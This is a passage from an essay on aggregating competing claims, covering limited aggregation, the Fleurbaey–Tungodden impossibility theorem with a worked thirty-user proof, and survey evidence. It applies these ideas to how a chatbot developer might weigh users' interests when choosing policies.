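### Claims too small to count

The rules so far depend on how badly off people are. *Limited aggregation* depends instead on how much each person stands to gain or lose, and does not allow small claims to be added up against a much larger one. The philosopher Frances Kamm defends a principle of this kind, and Scanlon suggested that a smaller harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to explain two common judgements: that we should save a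 large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one from death, and that we should save one person from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm.

In Voorhoeve's version, a person's claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and the right choice is the option with the largest total of relevant claims. Write $c_i$ for the strength of person $i$'s claim in favour of option $X$, and $c^*$ for the strongest claim against it. One simple way to score $X$ is then

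$$S(X) = \sum_{i\,:\,c_i \ge \theta c^*} c_i$$

A threshold $\theta$ of 0 gives an ordinary sum of claims, and at 1 the side with the strongest single claim wins. From here on, $\theta$ is 0.1 and a claim's strength is just the size of the gain or loss.

In the transmitter room case, Jones stands to lose 1,000 and each viewer 0.01. The viewers' claims fall far below the threshold of 100, so the station should rescue Jones however many people are watching. In the case of the insatiable user, A's claim of 0.02 is likewise irrelevant to B's claim of 0.70. This would still be true with forty users like A, although their combined claims of 0.80 would win under the sum.

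Whether the chart descriptions stay depends on the threshold. Each majority claim is one-eighth the size of a minority claim, so at a threshold of 0.1 the majority's claims count, and together they outweigh the minority's by 90 to 80. The descriptions stay if the threshold is 0.2, because the majority's claims are then too small to count.

Utility monsters have even more influence under this rule than under the sum. A claim of 150 makes claims of 1 irrelevant, so the rule would choose Special even if a million users preferred Common. That result is right if the hundredth user is in Jones's position, but terrible if that user merely loves ornate prose. Discounting the claims of well-off people helps only if the discount is large enough. The rule also rewards exaggeration more than the sum does, because a user who can report a gain more than ten times anyone else's makes all opposing claims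 irrelevant.

### How other claims change the verdict

Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) argues that the view fails when people on the same side have claims of different sizes. Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, from severe impairment 12, and from mild impairment 3. You can save one person from death or ten from severe impairment. The ten claims are relevant and total 120, so on this view you should save the ten.

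On one reading, which Tomlin calls *Anchor by Competition*, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Adding ten people with mild impairment to each side then reverses the verdict. The new claims on the dying person's side compete with severe impairment, so they count and raise that side's total to 130. The new claims on the other side compete with death, so they don't count.

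The alternative, *Anchor by Strength*, compares every claim with the strongest one on either side. Mild impairment then counts for neither group, and the ten still win. But under this reading, a group can lose because someone with a very strong claim joins it. Fifty people with mild impairment, whose claims total 150, outweigh ten with severe impairment, whose claims total 120. If a dying person joins the fifty, the mild claims become irrelevant, their side's total falls to 100, and it loses to the ten.

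Mann (2026) defends limited aggregation against prominent objections. One natural defence of Anchor by Competition is that satisfying one set of mild claims would mean leaving people severely impaired, while satisfying the other would mean letting someone die, so we should expect only one set to count. This is a fair reply about each individual claim, but it doesn't make the reversed verdict easier to accept.

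The view can also lead to circular choices. With the same numbers, it favours ten people with severe impairment over one dying person, fifty with mild impairment over the ten, and the dying person over the fifty. Tomlin thinks defenders can convincingly reply that "ought to be chosen over" need not be transitive, as "taller than" is. Even a utilitarian can face such a circle if one candidate for a prize would be especially miserable about losing to one particular rival. This reply seems right for a single rescue, but it is less reassuring for a developer who compares each new version of a chatbot only with the current one, and who could cycle through the same versions indefinitely.

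### One decision or several

Horton (2018) concludes in *Always Aggregate* that we should abandon limits on adding up. According to Horton, some versions of these limits let a losing group overtake a winning group even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims. This happens in Tomlin's example if the ten people who join the winning side have claims of 4 instead of 3, and an eleventh person with the same claim joins them. All eleven claims are still too weak to count against a death.

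Other versions give different answers when we combine two decisions. Under Anchor by Strength, one dying person outweighs fifty people with mild impairment. Separately, fifty others with mild impairment outweigh ten people with severe impairment. If we must instead save either both winning groups or both losing groups, the mild claims no longer count and the losing groups win by 120 to 100. A developer who reviewed two such changes separately would release a different chatbot from one who reviewed them together.

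Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, replies that this dilemma is neither fatal nor a real dilemma. A claim's weight could also shrink gradually as competing claims get stronger, instead of dropping to zero at a threshold. That would remove the sudden jumps, but the weight would still depend on who else is involved.

*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) examines a further difficulty, which arises from risk. Suppose a change to a chatbot's medical answers would reduce each user's chance of a harm of 100 by one in 100,000, but would impose a loss of 1 on one user. Each user's expected gain is 0.001, so their claims are irrelevant under the rule. With ten million users, following the rule would mean that about a hundred people suffer a harm of 100 to spare one person a loss of 1. Tomlin notes that Michael Otsuka accepts a less extreme result, in which many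 people's small risks of death can't be added together to outweigh one person's certainty of serious harm. A defender of the rule who rejects that result could count the hundred or so harms that will almost certainly happen, even though nobody knows who will suffer them.

Over a sequence of decisions, limited aggregation can leave everyone worse off even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a million viewers each get trapped once, during different broadcasts, and the station stops the broadcast for a rescue every time. Each viewer gains 1,000 from being rescued and loses about 10,000 from the other 999,999 interruptions. Every rescue was right according to limited aggregation, yet each viewer ends up about 9,000 worse off than if the station had never rescued anyone.

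Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, agrees that Horton's challenge doesn't depend on risk, but blames the principles about how choices should fit together over time. Wu argues that these principles conflict with other things we believe, for instance about options that are on a par. Someone who finds two careers too different to rank might reasonably switch from the first to the second, and later to a slightly worse version of the first. Each switch is permissible, although the person would have done better to keep the original career.

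That makes the sequence of rescues less puzzling, but the viewers are still 9,000 worse off. The station could avoid this by applying the rule once to its whole policy on rescues, since each viewer's many small losses would then add up to a large claim. A developer can similarly compare users' total rewards over many prompts and updates. This works when the losses fall on everyone in turn. It doesn't settle what to do when the same ten users lose the descriptions they need while everyone else's small gains add up, because over enough updates those gains become large enough to count.

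## Why no rule avoids both failures: the Fleurbaey–Tungodden theorem

The repairs so far have tended to fix one of two failures by bringing back the other. In the first, a single user dictates the outcome for everyone, as the insatiable user does under maximin. In the second, one user is sacrificed so that many others can each gain a little, as Jones is for the television viewers under the sum.

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved that this pattern is not just bad luck. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, consider someone who denies that tiny gains to many well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. If that person also thinks that copying the whole population should not change the verdict, they have to accept maximin, including its demand that any number of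 well-off people give up a lot for a tiny gain to the worst-off. (The utility monster is a separate problem, because its gains are enormous.)

### The six conditions

Let $u$ and $v$ be lists of rewards for the same users, and write $v \succsim u$ for "$v$ is at least as good as $u$". The theorem uses six conditions:

- **Non-aggregation.** A large enough gain to one of the worst-off users outweighs a small enough loss to each of the best-off, however many of them there are. There are reward levels $q < r$ and amounts $\alpha > \beta > 0$ such that $v \succsim u$ whenever a worst-off user $i$ gains at least $\alpha$ and stays at or below $q$, the best-off lose at most $\beta$ each and stay best-off at or above $r$, and nobody else's reward changes.
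- **Aggregation.** Large enough gains to everyone else outweigh a small enough loss to one user. For some population size and any list $u$ of that size, there are amounts $\gamma > \delta > 0$ such that $v \succsim u$ whenever $v_i \ge u_i - \delta$ for one user $i$ and $v_j \ge u_j + \gamma$ for all the others.
- **The transfer principle**, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Moving reward from a better-off user to a worse-off one does not make things worse, provided they don't change places. If $v_i = u_i - \varepsilon \ge v_j = u_j + \varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$ and nobody else's reward changes, then $v \succsim u$.
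- **Replication invariance.** Copying every user the same number of times does not change the ranking. If $k * u$ is the list $u$ with each user copied $k$ times, then $u \succsim v$ exactly when $k * u \succsim k * v$.
- **Weak Pareto.** If $v_i > u_i$ for every user $i$, then $v$ is better than $u$.
- **Transitivity.** If $w \succsim v$ and $v \succsim u$, then $w \succsim u$.

No ranking satisfies all six, even if it leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Non-aggregation and aggregation are much weaker than the rules they come from. Non-aggregation allows a large gain to the best-off to outweigh a small loss to the worst-off, and it applies only when some users are below $q$ and others above $r$. Aggregation doesn't require the policy with the larger total to rank higher.

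### The proof with thirty users

Suppose three users have rewards of 5, 30 and 30. Suppose also that non-aggregation holds with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $q = 10$ and $r = 20$, and that aggregation holds for these three users with $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$.

1. Lower the first user's reward by 1 and raise the others' by 3 each. By aggregation, (4, 33, 33) is at least as good as (5, 30, 30).
2. Copy every user ten times. By replication invariance, ten users at 4 and twenty at 33 are at least as good as ten at 5 and twenty at 30.
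3. Take 1 from each of the twenty better-off users and give 2 to one of the ten worst-off, who rises from 4 to 6. By non-aggregation, this is no worse, although the twenty lose 20 in total and only 2 reaches anyone.
4. Spread the gain. The user at 6 gives 0.2 to each of the other nine, which leaves all ten at 4.2. By the transfer principle, this is no worse either.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 three more times.

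| Stage | Ten worse-off users | Twenty better-off users |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, copied | 5 | 30 |
| After aggregation | 4 | 33 |
| After one round of taking and spreading | 4.2 | 32 |
| After two rounds | 4.4 | 31 |
| After three rounds | 4.6 | 30 |
| After four rounds | 4.8 | 29 |

Each row is at least as good as the one above it, so by transitivity the bottom row is at least as good as the top one. But all thirty users are worse off in the bottom row, so by weak Pareto the top row is better, which is a contradiction.

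The same construction works for other amounts if the better-off start far enough above $r$. The number of rounds must exceed $\gamma/\beta$, so that the better-off lose everything they gained. The number of copies must exceed the number of rounds times $\alpha/\delta$, so that the gains are spread too thinly to make up for the original loss. Nine copies, or 27 users, would have been enough here.

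A stronger version from 2015, by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and a colleague, gives an upper limit on the population needed for the conflict to arise once someone has named the amounts they find acceptable. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on endlessly large populations.

Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, explains the result intuitively. Under replication invariance, one person's influence on the ranking shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the population $n$ grows, so one person's claim can keep outweighing small losses to everyone else only if it has absolute priority. Sakamoto also proves that if non-aggregation applies at every reward level, instead of only below $q$ and above $r$, then leximin is the only rule that satisfies it along with replication invariance, strong Pareto and anonymity.

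In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne derive a similar contradiction from weaker conditions, without the transfer principle or weak Pareto. They require the changes to be strict improvements, and they assume that for any gain to a worst-off person, some loss to the best-off is small enough to be justified. They then need only rule out cycles, in which each option is better than the one before it and the first is better than the last. Asking only which options are permissible, instead of ranking them, doesn't help because in some cases none would be.

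### What each rule gives up

Every rule discussed so far must break at least one of the six conditions.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Non-aggregation |
| Power means with a finite exponent | Non-aggregation |
| Average mixed with the minimum | Non-aggregation, when users tie for worst-off |
| Maximin and leximin | Aggregation |
| Floor with absolute priority | Aggregation |
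| Limited aggregation | Transitivity |

A power mean with a finite exponent can make it very hard for many users to override one, but enough users always can. The mixture of the average and the minimum fails differently. If two users are tied at the bottom and only one gains, the minimum stays the same, so the ranking depends only on the average.

Fleurbaey and colleagues examine the version of the floor rule shown in the table. It ranks outcomes by the total shortfall of everyone below a minimum and uses gains above the minimum only to break ties, giving worse-off people more weight in both steps. Unlike maximin, it allows adding up gains and losses among people below the floor. However, with a floor of 5, raising one user from 4.8 to 4.9 would justify cutting everyone else from 50 to 5. The principle that no number of small losses to the rich can outweigh a real gain to the poor does not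 cover this case, because a loss of 45 is not small.

The regret rule escapes in another way. Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss a close relative, based on work by Scanlon and the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which picks the option whose largest complaint is smallest and breaks ties by the next largest. In their example, a person's complaint is the square root of the best reward they could have had, minus the square root of the reward they get. Suppose three policies give rewards of (1, 1, 15), (1, 0, 17) and (0, 0, 25), and we compare them two at a time. (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), because its largest complaint is 0.25 and the other's is 1. (1, 0, 17) beats (0, 0, 25), with a largest complaint of 0.88 against 1. But (0, 0, 25) beats (1, 1, 15), with a largest complaint of 1 against 1.13, which completes a cycle.

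If we instead measure complaints against the best reward available among all three policies, there is no cycle and (1, 0, 17) wins. But if we then remove the rejected policy (0, 0, 25), (1, 1, 15) wins. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne disagree about this. Two of them think that removing a rejected option should never make a chosen one impermissible, and the third thinks it sometimes can. I find that hard to accept for a chatbot because, as with the regret rule, whoever writes the list of candidate policies can influence the result.

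### What copying the population means for a chatbot

For a chatbot, replication invariance means that if the number of users grows tenfold and the mix of needs stays the same, the best policy stays the same. Developers usually learn from a sample, so a rule that depends on population size can select one policy for a thousand sampled users and another for the million people they represent, even if the sample is perfectly representative. The developer also has to decide whether the population means registered accounts, people active this month or everyone who will ever use the model.

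Rules that don't meet this condition can satisfy the other five. Fleurbaey and colleagues give the example of *geometric Gini* weights, which are 1 for the best-off person, 2 for the next, then 4, and so on. The worst-off person's weight is always greater than everyone else's combined, so a gain to that person outweighs a loss of the same size to each of the others. But that weight is finite, so gains to others can still outweigh a small enough loss to the worst-off person.

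With two people, this rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15. If we copy each person once, it ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. Fleurbaey and colleagues think replication invariance is compelling, but they suggest one might accept such a reversal because the same degree of inequality might be more alarming in a larger population, where more people are badly off.

*Rank-discounted utilitarianism* is a more general rule of this type. The worst-off person has a weight of 1, and each step up the ranking divides the weight by a fixed factor. Sakamoto shows that even a factor close to 1 has extreme effects in a large population. Suppose the factor is 1.01 and the rule adds up the weighted square roots of people's wellbeing. The rule then ranks a population of a million people at 100 each above one in which one person has 90, 999 have 100 and the remaining 999,000 have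 300. One person's loss of 10 outweighs a gain of 200 for each of 999,000 others, because people that far up the ranking have almost no weight. This is the tyranny of non-aggregation again, although the rule meets the theorem's aggregation condition when the population is small.

### An attempt to reconcile the two principles

Sakamoto's paper, revised in 2025, looks for a rule that does better. It separates two ideas that "aggregation" can cover. *Ratio aggregation* requires that large gains for a big enough share of the population outweigh one person's small loss. *Quantitative aggregation* requires the same once a fixed number of people gain, however large the population is. Sakamoto proves that quantitative aggregation conflicts with non-aggregation and weak Pareto even without replication invariance or the transfer principle. Ratio aggregation does not, and this rule satisfies both for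 suitable amounts:

$$V_n(u) = \lambda_n \sum_{i:\,u_i<\theta} (u_i-\theta) + (1-\lambda_n)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i$$

The first term adds up how far users fall below a threshold $\theta$, and the second is the average. The weight $\lambda_n$ is between 0 and 1 and can depend on the number of users. Only the second term divides by $n$, so a point for someone below the threshold counts as much as $1+n\lambda_n/(1-\lambda_n)$ points for someone above it. This is the same exchange rate as in the mixture of the average and the minimum, but here it applies to everyone below the threshold, so they keep their protection even when an unrelated user is worse off.

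The rule does well on the earlier cases. Suppose $\lambda_n = 0.2$, the threshold is 5, and the ten screen-reader users would each fall from 10 to 2 without the chart descriptions. Their shortfalls below the threshold would total 30 points, which lowers the score by 6. The most that any majority could add by gaining 1 each is 0.8, so the rule keeps the descriptions. For the insatiable user, the rule chooses Q over P at any threshold, which spares user B a loss of 0.70. Like a floor, though, it doesn't help people whose losses leave them above the threshold.

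The problem appears when the user base grows. Suppose that one user in a hundred is below the threshold and would lose 1 from a change, while the other 99 are above it and would gain 1 each. At $\lambda_n = 0.2$, the loss lowers the score by 0.2 and the higher average adds about 0.78, so the developer should make the change. With four hundred users in the same proportions, the four losses lower the score by 0.8 and the higher average still adds about 0.78, so the developer should reject it. Reducing $\lambda_n$ as users join could prevent this reversal by keeping the exchange rate fixed, but then the gains of enough well-off users could again outweigh anyone's loss.

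One user can also still override a fairly large group. With a million users and $\lambda_n = 0.2$, a point below the threshold is worth about 250,000 points above it. The rule therefore rejects a change that would give a hundred better-off users 50 points each but take 0.1 points from one user below the threshold. A hundred people are a negligible share of a million, so ratio aggregation doesn't protect them. Sakamoto's result about fixed numbers implies that every transitive rule satisfying non-aggregation and weak Pareto has a problem of this kind.

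Sakamoto points out that the rule also fails in the other direction. It accepts lowering one person from 0 to −100 to raise everyone else from 100 to 200. The example is named after Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's misery. Capping how much wellbeing can count might prevent this trade, but large gains to people near the cap would then count for almost nothing.

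If a developer makes one decision for a known, fixed population, replication invariance is probably the easiest condition to drop. For a service whose number of users changes every month, I think it is better to drop the words "however many" from non-aggregation. The developer can then require thousands of small losses to outweigh one serious gain without claiming that no number could. But an exchange rate high enough to protect one user from a million others also lets that user block a hundred, so someone still has to choose the rate.

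### What people reject when asked

The 2015 work also included a questionnaire, with participants at the London School of Economics and the Norwegian School of Economics. In one scenario, people with incomes of £50,000 would each lose £1 so that someone on £10,000 could gain. In another, a poorer person would lose £1 so that richer people could gain £100 each. About half saw the scenarios in the opposite order. Most participants rejected both tyrannies. They thought a gain to the poorer person could justify small losses to richer people, and that large enough gains to others could justify the poorer person's loss of £1.

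Respondents also stated how large the poorer person's gain had to be in the first scenario and how many people had to gain in the second. Their answers varied widely. For the size of the gain, 37.1% of answers were below a tenth of the median and 15.1% were more than ten times the median. For the number of people, the corresponding shares were 44.6% and 35.9%, and in 22.6% of answers a single person gaining £100 was enough.

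Such answers make it possible to work out when a participant's views would conflict. Suppose someone thinks a gain of £1,000 is large enough in the first scenario and ten people are enough in the second. The better-off gain £100 and then lose £1 a round, so the proof needs 101 rounds. It also needs just over 101,000 copies of a group of eleven. If this person also accepts the other conditions, their views contradict each other in a population of about 1.1 million, which is small compared with a popular chatbot's user base.

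Many people might not accept the other conditions, though. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, review a study by Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell of 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel. One question was whether a community would be better off with incomes of (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) or (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). By the transfer principle, the second list is better, because the person with 7 gives 1 to the person with 4. Only 47% of the students agreed with the principle when it was presented in numbers, and 33% when it was presented in words.

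The students may have had a sensible reason to reject the transfer. It brings the two people in the middle closer together but leaves the poorest person further behind the next poorest. The questions were also about incomes, so someone could reject a transfer of money while accepting the principle for wellbeing. But rejecting the transfer principle wouldn't make people's views consistent if they accept the stronger forms of non-aggregation or aggregation that conflict even without it.

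Some of the resistance to adding up may not be a moral principle. *One, Two, Many* (Goethe University Frankfurt, 2016), by Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, reports experiments in which people decided whether to provide something that benefited themselves or another person but imposed a cost on each member of a group. They often provided it even when the group was so large that the total cost far exceeded the benefit. Up to two-thirds gave similar weight to small and large groups. Scanlon could say they were right to ignore the numbers, but they may not have multiplied the cost by the number of people. Their choices therefore don't give a developer clear support for non-aggregation.

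A developer who took the exponent from a survey would also be relying heavily on how the questions were worded. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a representative survey in Finland by Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo, which used two questions to measure how much people disliked inequality. One asked whether to tax high earners to help low earners when part of the money would be lost on the way. The other asked people to choose between two distributions of wages. If we treat the answers as choices made with a power mean of incomes, the median exponent is above 0.5 for the tax question and below −2 for the wage question. In the chart example, 114 users could override the ten who need descriptions if the exponent were 0.5, but it would take 1,383 if it were −2.

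### Choosing principles for an AI assistant behind a veil

The philosopher Iason Gabriel has proposed selecting principles for AI from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose a principle without knowing how it would affect them personally. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, which reports five studies with about 2,500 participants. They argue that the public can evaluate a principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices because a principle is easier to understand and discuss.

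In one version, participants played a game in which each member of a group harvested trees from their own field, and some fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would maximise the group's total harvest, mainly by working in the dense fields, or help the worst-off members. People who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They also mentioned fairness more often and were more likely to keep their choice after learning their position. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference.

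This supports giving the worst-off some priority, but not maximin in particular. We can't tell from a choice between two principles how much of the total harvest people would give up for one more tree in the poorest field. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students, who could also choose an income floor, almost never chose to maximise the lowest income. The two sets of experiments are compatible if people want to protect the worst-off without giving up too much of the total, which is also what most participants in the 2015 questionnaire wanted.

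It is also unclear whether choices behind a veil of ignorance are the right ones to use. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people choose differently behind a veil than when they act as a social planner, deciding for others with no stake in the outcome. A developer is closer to the planner, whereas Rawls meant the veil for people choosing principles for a society they would live in.

Majority support doesn't make a rule right, and the theorem shows that the majority's judgements may be inconsistent with each other. Surveys can still serve as evidence in what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* describes a role for empirical studies in this process, including when people formulate the principles. Schokkaert and Tarroux add that a philosopher's intuitions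 may be biased, especially if the philosopher is a well-paid professor, so other people's judgements are a useful check. A rule that most users find unacceptable would also be hard to maintain.

Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest a study in two rounds, in which people answer simple questions, see what their answers imply, and then answer again. A developer could run such a study using the proof. Users who had rejected both tyrannies would see the thirty users' rewards at each step, ending with everyone worse off, and would say which step they no longer accept. Their answers could still depend on how the developer presented the steps, but they would show which condition people are most willing to give up once they know they can't keep all six.
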